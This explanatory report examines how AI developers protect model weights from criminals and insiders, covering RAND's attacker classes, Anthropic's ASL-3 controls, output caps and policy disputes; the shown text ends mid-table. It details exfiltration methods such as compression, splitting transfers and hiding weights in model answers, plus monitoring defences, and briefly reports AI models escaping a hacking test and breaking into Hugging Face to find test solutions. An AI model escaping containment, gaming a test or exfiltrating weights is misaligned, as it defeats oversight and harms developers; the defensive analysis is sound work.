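# Securing AI model weights against attackers weaker than the leading states

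## Model weights, attacker tiers and the argument for partial security

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training repeatedly adjusts until the model performs well. Nearly everything the model can do depends on them. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions or trillions of weights, stored in files that can reach terabytes. Anyone with a copy of those files and enough computing power can run the model. This makes the weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, an obvious target for thieves.

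Most developers do not claim that they could keep their weights from a leading state determined to steal them. They can still make theft hard for criminals, for employees who hold a grudge or have found a buyer, and for states with smaller hacking services. One argument for paying for this partial security, which probably would not stop the strongest attackers, is that it could limit how many actors obtain a dangerous model. If a single powerful state steals the model, two actors hold it, whereas dozens might if any competent gang can steal it. How much that difference is worth depends on claims about attackers, what thieves do with stolen models, and how fast everyone else catches up, and people can reasonably doubt each of them.

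### What a thief gets

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of developing it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not including the research behind them. It estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write; a thousand make about 750 words). At that price, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The figures are old, but the large gap between training and running costs is what makes theft attractive. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but may be able to work it out from the weights themselves.

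A developer also loses control over how a stolen copy is used. Customers normally send their requests to a frontier model on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor requests, refuse some and close accounts. It can do none of this when a thief runs the model on their own machines. Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests, but a thief who has the weights can undo that training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the behaviour they want. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, made both points in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation appears. Nevo thought newer models do matter for economic competition between countries. But he worried more that somebody would use a model to do something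 terrible, which the original company couldn't prevent by having a better model a few months later.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, compares the theft of weights with the theft of know-how. A weight file gives its holder a capability ready for use. A new training method can improve every model its holder builds from then on, which may make it worth more than any single model, but only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. A criminal gang could do a good deal with stolen weights if it had the hardware to run them, but little with the methods used to build a frontier model except sell them. Keeping out weaker attackers therefore makes the most sense for weights.

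Outsiders can also obtain weights without stealing them. A developer may give copies to selected researchers, or let a customer run the model on the customer's own machines, and a recipient may then pass the files on or post them online. Securing the developer's servers doesn't prevent this; the risk depends on whom the developer trusts with a copy. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. A developer may also deliberately publish the weights for everyone, after which, RAND observes, there is no longer any value in protecting a particular copy. An employee who copies weights for a rival is stealing them, even with a valid login. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same test to know-how, judging by whether the transfer was unauthorised, whatever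 access the person had.

These distinctions matter a lot when counting how many parties hold a model's weights. A theft may add one holder, who has reasons to keep quiet about it, while a public release adds everyone who downloads the files.

### RAND's five classes of attack and five levels of defence

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists, and sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. The table summarizes the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in full. The people, time and money listed are for one operation against one target.

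| Class of attack | People, time and budget | Starting position | Typical cases | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the organisation | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
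| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer means | Major attack infrastructure but no access; the insider has access already | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
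| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access that took decades to build | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

The scale ranks operations rather than actors, so one state's operations can fall into two classes. Its ordinary operations, which the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 times a year, are OC4, and its few highest-priority operations are OC5. A half-hearted attempt by a capable criminal group counts as OC2. Insiders and crime syndicates share a class because defending against each takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

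Because OC4 includes state-sponsored groups, partial security "short of stopping the top states" could mean either SL3 or SL4. A developer at SL3 has prepared for syndicates and insiders, but has no particular reason to expect that it would stop a foreign intelligence service, even a middling one doing routine work. A developer at SL4 should stop most such operations, including the top states' routine ones, and remains exposed mainly to their priority operations. The definitions don't name North Korea or Iran, but a serious attempt by either would plausibly be an OC4 operation, so those states could still obtain the weights from a developer at SL3 but probably not from one at SL4. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience considerably more than SL3, because the developer has to limit the ways into its systems to the few that its staff can check, harden and monitor thoroughly,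 often by hand.

The definitions are also more hedged at higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, an SL4 system can likely thwart "most" standard operations of the leading institutions, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. Even a system that would probably stop any single attack may fail against repeated attempts. If a hypothetical system defeats 95 per cent of the operations against it and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. RAND similarly warns that its own estimates of how feasible each kind of attack is concern a single operation, and that the likelihood that somebody succeeds rises with the number of attempts.

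RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that the measures for it might take about five years to develop and deploy. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data centre that runs models behind one-way data links and could be built today from proven technology. The design accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and the report recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This qualifies the 2024 judgement, but it does not give a company a way to serve a frontier model to the general public at SL5.

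The experts also disagreed about what the upper levels require. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. For SL4 and SL5, the opinions RAND collected ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker to the view that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The first view, if right, nearly removes the distinction between partial and full security, while the second would mean that full security is impossible.

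*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that AI capabilities as of April 2026 made offensive hacking much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. An earlier RAND study had found no statistically significant benefit to people who used AI for such tasks. RAND classifies attackers by their people, time and money, so an amateur with a good AI agent still counts as OC1 but may now be more capable than that class implies. The ranking of attackers can still hold, but defences that a developer built for the OC2 attackers of 2024 may now stop fewer people than it assumed.

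### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for partial security needs all of the following.

1. Attackers differ in capability, by enough that a defence can stop some of them and not others.
2. Controls that a developer can afford do stop the weaker ones.
3. The risk from a model depends on how many actors hold its weights, and on which actors they are.
4. The first thief does not soon pass the weights on, whether by sale, gift, publication, carelessness or a second theft.
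5. The attackers who failed cannot soon get the same capability in another way, for instance by training their own model, by training one on the outputs of the original (distillation), or by downloading an equally capable model whose developer has published the weights.

If attackers differ in capability and affordable controls work, fewer actors will succeed in stealing weights. Fewer thefts reduce harm only if additional holders add risk, and people will disagree about that depending on what they fear. Someone who worries mainly about rivalry between great powers may think most of the damage is done once the leading rival has the model. Additional holders matter much more to someone who worries about a terrorist group or a reckless minor state, because each one adds to the chance that somebody is willing to use the model for mass harm.

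The controls also have to cover every route to the weights. RAND lists 38 kinds of attack, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and break-ins, and warns that extra spending against one category does not make up for a gap in another. Excellent encryption won't protect the weights if staff are never checked, or if a forgotten second copy sits on a poorly guarded server. To be useful, partial security therefore has to be a complete defence against weak attackers.

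The argument depends heavily on the word "soon" in its premises about onward spread and about other routes. It does not require a stolen model to stay with its thief forever. Partial security can delay others from getting the capability, and the delay is valuable if people use it to prepare for when the capability is common. The length of the delay is uncertain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that trend held and the better methods spread, the computing power needed to match one of today's models would fall to an eighth in two years, so an actor with an eighth of the computing power needed today could then train an equal model without stealing anything. That is a reason to judge security by the delay it brings, and to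 put less effort into securing models that others will soon match. RAND (2024) likewise lists, among the considerations for choosing a security level, whether comparable capabilities are already available elsewhere.

### Who defends security short of perfection

RAND does not itself make the argument for partial security. It presents its levels as a tool for matching measures to attackers and says they do not imply which outcome a developer should aim for. Some of its advice still fits a gradual approach. It recommends that organisations generally get one level working properly before spending on the next, since costs rise steeply. It also lists several urgent measures, such as cutting the number of people with access to the weights, and it considered most of these measures feasible within about a year.

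Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who write about protecting know-how, go somewhat further and find meaningful improvements available at every level. They judge that level 3 adds protection against insiders and organised crime and is probably still achievable "within recognizable corporate structures". Their level 3 for know-how includes the SL3 measures for weights and adds more, so if they are right, an ordinary company can probably reach SL3 for its weights as well. This supports the claim that affordable controls stop weaker attackers, but the support comes from expert judgement, and no one has tested the claim by counting attacks on companies at different levels. The support does not extend to SL4, which the same researchers expect to cause serious disruption and perhaps to require government help.

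*Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), by Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, answers people who think that AI systems cannot be protected from sophisticated state attackers, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worth it. It is the essay most likely to come up in discussions of partial security, but it defends a different position. Brundage concedes that attackers need to succeed only once. He also accepts that the leading companies are at most a few months ahead of one another, so none could accept a measure that halved its pace. And he suspects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, since a researcher can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two.

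Brundage argues that model weights are easier to protect because they are large and almost nobody needs direct access to them. Even researchers inside the company mostly need only the model's answers. A developer can therefore let questions and answers through and cap the rate at which all other data leaves. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which would take about 23 days to copy out at one megabyte per second. Brundage wants a design that makes stealing a model cost much more than recreating it. To the objection that a rival can simply distil the model through its public interface, he replies that distillation will sometimes not be enough and that some weights will always be worth guarding.

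Brundage gives up protecting algorithms to defend the weights against everyone, including states, whereas the argument from numbers gives up on stopping the strongest attackers and defends against the rest. One can accept either position without the other. If Brundage is right that good engineering can keep even sophisticated states away from the weights, partial security is a step toward keeping them out. If he is too hopeful, the argument from numbers is still a reason for partial security. Brundage also cares about who holds the weights: "it does matter who has the most capable weights and who doesn't." But he offers this as a reason to protect weights rather than algorithms, and he does not compare one extra holder with ten.

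### The public record

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review, reports no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was serious but was not a documented theft of a frontier developer's weights. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* recounts how OpenAI's models, during an internal test of their hacking ability, exploited a previously unknown flaw, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in search of the test's solutions. Hugging Face had warned that internal datasets and user credentials were exposed.

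The absence of publicly known thefts of frontier model weights is somewhat better evidence that criminals have not yet stolen them than that states have not. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most of the advanced, persistent intrusions that come to light have already gone on for years. A state that had copied a frontier model in 2025 would have every reason to say nothing, and the developer might not know. A criminal gang that wants a ransom or a buyer, however, has to tell somebody what it has. Even for criminals, the absence of known thefts doesn't show whether security kept them out or whether few of them have seriously tried.

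## Security controls that stop criminals, and what they cost

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls the company, which makes the Claude models, put in place to keep weights from most non-state attackers. RAND's benchmarks list the measures its experts thought each security level needs. The measures in both documents give a developer several chances to stop a thief after the first break-in but before the thief copies the weights.

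### From the first break-in to the weights

Anthropic lists four ways in: employees' laptops and phones, software that the company depends on, its offices, and its cloud servers. An attacker may need only an old flaw that prompt updates would have fixed. The hackers who broke into LastPass, which makes a password manager, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, and RAND notes that a fix had existed for more than two years. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware used flaws from 2010 to 2012 in attacks between 2015 and 2018, and had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018.

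A hardware login key, a small device that an employee plugs in or taps to log in, protects against stolen passwords. It responds only to the genuine site, so a criminal who tricks somebody into typing a password on a fake page still can't get in. It does much less against an attacker who already controls the laptop and can wait for the employee to log in. To keep attackers from getting that control, Anthropic uses allowlisting, which lets a computer run only programs the company has approved, so malware in an attachment doesn't start. Anthropic claims only that allowlisting and its monitoring software block less sophisticated malware. That limited claim seems right, since a better attacker can exploit a flaw in an approved program.

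An attacker who gets past these controls often has only one ordinary employee's access, which shouldn't include the weights. They then have to search for a more powerful account, a badly configured server or a forgotten copy of the model. At SL2, RAND therefore calls for the developer to keep weights only on servers and monitor the copies, which it describes as a prerequisite for many other controls. The developer can also set out decoys, known as honeypots, which are servers or files that look valuable but that no employee has a reason to open. Opening one sets off an alarm. Decoys probably work better on outsiders who have to explore than on an employee who knows where the real weights are.

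One stolen account should not be enough to reach the weights. An Anthropic employee who needs access has to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. A thief therefore has to fool or recruit two people, or find a flaw in the approval system. At SL3, RAND calls for authorised users to work with the weights only through software that makes copying them hard. The developer keeps this software small and simple, so that an attacker has less to exploit.

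Developers look for gaps in these controls by red-teaming, which means paying skilled people to attack their systems. RAND's SL3 calls for a well-funded, elite outside team that can see the designs and code and also plays the part of a malicious insider. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming came second in cost-effectiveness. Some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and they disclosed this interest.

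Anthropic used such exercises to find controls it had overlooked, and outside auditors suggested important improvements to its initial design. In May 2025, the company still counted "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as unfinished work. Exceptions matter a lot because a thief needs only one. How often a good red team manages to steal the weights would be much better evidence of security than the number of controls.

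### How long two terabytes take to leave

A thief's last step is to get the files out, and, as Brundage argues, the size of the weights helps the defender. The trillion-parameter model described earlier takes up two terabytes, so transferring it at 1 gigabit per second takes about 4.4 hours. If the developer caps outbound data at 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes about 18.5 days.

Such a cap gives the security staff more than two weeks to notice the theft and cut the connection. Anthropic had introduced preliminary limits by May 2025. It hopes to make them low enough that it would very probably detect a thief before the transfer finished, even if the thief had compromised much of its system. To set the limits, the company also had to learn how data leaves its systems, which it says has improved its ability to detect attacks.

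A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, claim that attackers could shrink a model by 16 to 100 times with little loss. Developers who compress a model normally want it to still run fast, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it afterwards with some further training. The table shows how such compression would affect the two-terabyte example.

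| Cap on outbound data | No compression | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | under 3 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 28 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 116 days | 18.5 days |

The evidence that weights can be compressed 100 times or more is thin. Brown and colleagues ran full tests only on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, which are tiny by frontier standards. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 per cent. The smaller model, compressed about 14 times and then repaired with further training, scored 54.9 per cent, against 56.5 for the original. The larger one fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent when compressed about 10 times, although it received only a twentieth as much repair training. The claim of 100 times or more rests on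 a 70-billion-parameter model whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but they did not fully evaluate its performance. A prudent developer might plan for compression of 10 or 20 times and treat 100 as possible.

Thieves can also split the transfer across servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If the developer has capped each server separately at 10 megabits per second, the attacker can take all two terabytes in 160 seconds. A cap on the total traffic leaving the data centre avoids this problem. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. A developer with copies in several data centres has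 to add up the traffic from all of them, since a thief could take a different part from each.

A thief can steal a model's weights by hiding them in its ordinary answers. Brown and colleagues modelled this for a system of roughly GPT-4's size, with 28.8 trillion bits of weights. They assumed that the attacker already controls the server and runs 200,000 fake accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day. A tenth of that text can carry hidden data, so the attacker can extract 4.8 billion bits a day. At that rate, extracting the weights would take 6,000 days uncompressed, or about 188 days if compressed 32 times. They also assumed that the defender has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing on any given day, so the chance of escaping notice for T days is 0.999 to the power T. This is about 0.2 per cent for the uncompressed weights and 83 per cent for the compressed ones. If each account also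 received one image a day, extracting the compressed weights would take under four days.

Rinberg and colleagues developed a way to detect stolen data hidden in a model's answers. A language model picks its words using computer-generated random numbers, which anyone who knows the starting value, or seed, can reproduce. A separate, trusted server can rerun a question with the same seed and check whether the model would have given that answer. Small differences between machines still leave an attacker a little room to hide data. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, they estimated that less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the answers could still carry stolen data, and that stealing a one-terabyte model would therefore take more than 200 days instead of about one. They present the method as a step from SL3 towards SL4, and a developer worried only about criminals may not need it.

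The more text a company's customers receive, the looser its cap on output has to be. In Brown and colleagues' analysis, the average user receives 240,000 bits of text a day. A cap of 10 megabits per second would be enough for about 3.6 million users if they spread their requests evenly over the day. A service with 100 million users would need about 278 megabits per second, and at that rate two terabytes could leave in 16 hours. A popular model's customers may therefore receive more data in a day than the weights contain. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and could be imposed without much harm to legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it.

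Text compresses much better than weights do, which may let a developer set a tighter upload cap. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes placing a weaker model, whose theft the developer could tolerate, on both sides of the boundary. The strong model then needs to send only what the weaker one would not have predicted, which in an optimistic case might average a tenth of a bit per token. Its author, who claims no security expertise, saw a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply prevent every theft that doesn't involve getting past the data centre's physical security, and a 60 per cent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable models could send even less, by answering a weaker model's questions in only a few bits and leaving it to write the full text for the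 user.

Output limits have gaps that changing the size of the cap won't fix. An attacker who controls the software that enforces a cap can switch it off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for stopping the top states, therefore puts the cap in hardware. According to the standard, this works only while the model is much larger than the answers that have to leave. Someone could also carry two terabytes out on a pocket-sized drive, so the SL3 measures include guarding data centres and sweeping them for unauthorised devices. Redwood Research points out that an attacker may leave the weights where they are and run the model unmonitored inside the developer's own data centre. This is still harmful, but the developer can stop it after finding out.

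Brown and colleagues also tried changing the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. They had more success with a hidden watermark that records when and where a copy was made. It survived a short round of further training, though they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark could help investigators trace a model that a criminal has sold or published, but it doesn't prevent theft.

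### What RAND's experts thought attackers could do

To judge which attackers a developer must prepare for, RAND asked experts to rate how feasible each of its 38 kinds of attack was for each of the five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Researchers showed the experts draft scores, collected corrections and held in-person workshops to discuss them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the result as a rough centre of opinion, not a mathematical average. RAND disregarded experts' claims that an attack was infeasible when known cases contradicted them.

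Each score is for one operation by the most capable actor in its class. The operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when more steps remain. The target is usually assumed to be an average technology company with only SL1 measures. A high score for a crime syndicate therefore means that ordinary companies are vulnerable to it, but is weak evidence of how the syndicate would do against partial security such as SL3.

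Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. RAND judged that criminals and ordinary insiders probably can't carry these out, so a developer who wants to stop only such attackers can skip defending against these eight, which still leaves as many as 30 kinds of attack. Skipping them probably saves more money than their number suggests, because defences against spy agencies tend to be expensive.

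The experts agreed far more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They also agreed much more about ordinary hacking, such as stealing credentials or exploiting software flaws, than about physical break-ins, supply-chain attacks, human spies and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as a machine's radio emissions. This agreement strengthens the case for partial security, which relies mostly on judgements about weak attackers and familiar methods. But the experts could all be wrong in the same direction, and RAND warned that the scores might understate the threat because some attacks are still unknown.

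The scores are also judgements made in 2024. Brown and colleagues and Rinberg and colleagues have since run experiments on exfiltration, but they studied compression and detection on small models and did not measure how often real attackers get in. Sperisen and colleagues found that AI now helps novices hack, which is a reason to expect some scores for weak attackers to rise. RAND assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the matching attack. If AI tools bring one of the eight state-level attacks within a criminal gang's reach, the defence against it belongs in SL3 under that rule, and partial security becomes more expensive.

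### Why many weak attackers are a problem

Criminals could make far more attempts than the twenty in the earlier example. Suppose 200 groups each try once, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. To reduce that to about 10 per cent, the developer has to cut each group's chance twentyfold, to 0.05 per cent. Because there are many more criminals than leading intelligence services, a defence against criminals has to fail very rarely to be much use.

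Developers can reach such low failure rates by making an attacker defeat several defences in a row, among other ways. RAND calls for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stops 90 per cent of the attackers who reach it, two layers let 1 per cent through, and the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is the 87 per cent given above. Four layers let 0.01 per cent through, which cuts that chance to about 2 per cent. This works only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off all four, they give little more protection than a single layer against a thief who has stolen that administrator's account.

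The attempts are not fully independent either, which may help the defender. If the 1 per cent is the chance that the system contains a flaw any competent gang would find, then either all 200 gangs get in or none does, and the chance of at least one theft stays at 1 per cent. Real systems probably fall between this case and full independence. A developer that notices failed attempts can also learn from them and fix weaknesses before the next attempt, which is a good reason to spend money on monitoring as well as on barriers.

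### What the controls cost

Anthropic added more than 100 controls to meet its own standard, which is aimed at roughly the same attackers as SL3. In May 2025, 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent it had expected to need. This figure overstates the staff needed to protect weights alone, because these people protect much else, but it leaves out the time other employees spend on approvals and reviews. The company said its new checks on code changes had not significantly slowed its engineers, partly because Claude helps review routine changes. This is self-reported, but it fits Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' view that ordinary companies can probably reach this level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a security team of this size looks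 affordable by comparison.

The loss of research speed is harder to measure, and much of it depends on how many people can reach the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the developer cuts this number sharply, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Each person with access is one more target for theft or bribery, but a laboratory where only 20 people can work with the newest model may fall behind one where 500 can. RAND thinks better interfaces can ease much of this conflict, because a researcher who can run experiments on a model without being able to copy it adds much less risk. If so, security depends more on how many people can export the weights than on how many can use the model.

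SL4 requires much more of the developer. RAND's measures at this level don't rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, so the developer needs specialised devices to enforce output limits and guard every external connection. It may also have to change how it sets up its data centres. It needs staff who can find previously unknown software flaws, have dealt with intelligence agencies, and have the authority to put security ahead of other departments' wishes. The experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture.

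SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which a chip keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. It ranked fourth in importance in Gekker and colleagues' survey. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps between commercial chips and SL5's requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, the protection depends partly on a separate processor, and vendors don't claim that commercial designs withstand physical attacks. A developer can't close these gaps by spending more on its own staff, because new security features in chips take years to develop.

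Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures sufficient against every attacker. That looks too optimistic, though a developer who wants to stop only criminals and ordinary insiders doesn't need it to be true. The evidence against it includes the eight attacks that only states are likely to manage, and break-ins at organisations that had invested heavily in security, among them American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. The Microsoft hackers took source code, which is much easier to move than terabytes of weights, so a developer that uses the size of its model well might do better. But hardware-enforced output limits, which take the most advantage of that size, first appear in RAND's benchmark at SL4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

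Protection against the leading states costs far more. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities in the United States would take "tens of billions in funding". He proposes that the government own them, because a company suffers only a fraction of the harm from a theft and falls behind its competitors if it alone spends heavily on security. His estimate is for a national building programme, not for what SL4 or SL5 would cost a single company.

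The SL5 draft would also restrict how developers train models. It would keep each store of weights in a single building and allow large transfers out only on hand-carried encrypted drives. A company that trains one model across several distant data centres might have to stop doing so, or exchange updates once a day by courier. Thiergart and colleagues say this may prove infeasible and list it among their open questions.

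## Which attackers developers and laws undertake to stop

A developer that lacks the resources to stop every attacker must choose which ones to try to stop. Anthropic publishes its choice in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, first released in September 2023. Under the 2025 version, the company had to protect a model's weights better once the model could do certain dangerous things or the company could no longer rule this out. Since February 2026, the company has promised less about how it will secure more dangerous models and has instead recommended stronger security for the whole industry.

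### The line Anthropic drew in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) security for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to get and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The stated reason is that such a model could greatly increase the number of actors able to do such damage. This is close to the argument from numbers and explains why the company concentrates on the larger group of less skilled thieves. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution before determining whether the model needed it.

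The standard calls for Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The table shows which attackers that covers. The RAND classes are approximate because Anthropic groups attackers differently from RAND.

| Attacker | Covered by ASL-3? | Closest RAND class |
|---|---|---|
| Politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies | Yes | OC1 to OC3 |
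| State-sponsored campaigns that use broad, untargeted methods | Yes | OC1 or OC2 |
| Employees who cannot get access to systems that process weights | Yes | OC3 |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | No | OC3 |
| Employees whom a state has recruited or coerced | No | OC4 or OC5 |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing | No | OC4 |
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No | OC4 or OC5 |

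Anthropic left out targeted state attacks and the ten or so best-resourced groups because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that helps beginners. Anthropic could therefore argue that stopping states mattered less for this model, without claiming that it was impossible. But this argument covers only what the first thief would do. If a state stole the weights and then sold or lost them, beginners could obtain them.

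The figure of ten may also go out of date. Anthropic describes these groups as able to develop new attacks that exploit previously unknown flaws. If AI tools give more criminal gangs that ability, as Sperisen and colleagues' findings suggest they might, Anthropic will have to either exclude more groups or defend against attacks it had set aside. Excluding more would be hard to justify, since an ordinary gang with better hacking tools would still lack weapons scientists.

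### The insiders it stopped covering

On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic widened the group of insiders it does not undertake to stop. The policy had previously excluded explicitly only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2.2 excludes all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state is behind them, and all insiders working for a state.

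Anthropic counts an employee as a sophisticated insider if they have standing access to systems that process weights, or can request temporary access, even if they know nothing about hacking. Employees who can't get that access are basic insiders. Anthropic doesn't claim that ASL-3 stops sophisticated insiders, who are the employees best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to deal with insiders who already have access, so ASL-3 is weaker in this respect.

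Critics objected to the timing, because Anthropic announced about a week later that ASL-3 was in force. They said a company shouldn't weaken a standard just before claiming to meet it. They also noted that the policy does not define "systems that process model weights" or specify how many employees can request access to them. The exclusion could therefore cover only a few dozen people or most of the company's researchers.

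Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote, and said it would strengthen its protections against such insiders as it prepared for higher security levels. Its reason for leaving out states does not apply to insiders, because an employee acting alone has no weapons programme and may sell the weights to someone who has none either. A better defence of the change is that the excluded employees still face controls, such as the two-person approval rule. The revision may also have brought the policy closer to what the company could honestly claim. But the critics have a good point about the timing, and the change does not seem minor, because it excludes the people with the easiest route to the weights.

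There is a separate dispute over who counts as a corporate spy. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the term must cover espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic relies on these companies' data centres, where some of their staff can physically reach the machines. One reply is that such staff count as sophisticated insiders, and so have been out of scope since May 2025. The essay's reading fits the text better, because "insider" normally means a company's own employees and contractors, and Anthropic deals with outside partners separately, requiring them to apply equivalent controls.

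This dispute matters less to the argument from numbers than it might seem. If one of these companies itself decided to steal the weights, that would add only one holder, and the company would have a great deal to lose if anyone found out. A technician there who copied the weights for money would be a much bigger problem, because the buyer could be anyone.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for a higher security standard, ASL-4, to protect models that could dramatically speed up AI development from theft by "state-level adversaries", but left the details for later. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had originally committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and that since October 2024 the levels had referred to increasingly strict safeguards, without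 requiring the company to define future ones in advance.

### What the policy has promised since February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Nevo makes the same point about security spending. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that some of the industry recommendations were previously commitments Anthropic made on its own.

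The table compares the security terms of version 2.2 with those of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. It simplifies the capabilities, and their exact definitions changed between the two versions.

| What the model can do | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, Anthropic's own plan | Version 3.4, recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
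| Help people with basic training to make known kinds of weapon | ASL-3, against non-state thieves | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that theft won't make individuals or small teams significantly more dangerous |
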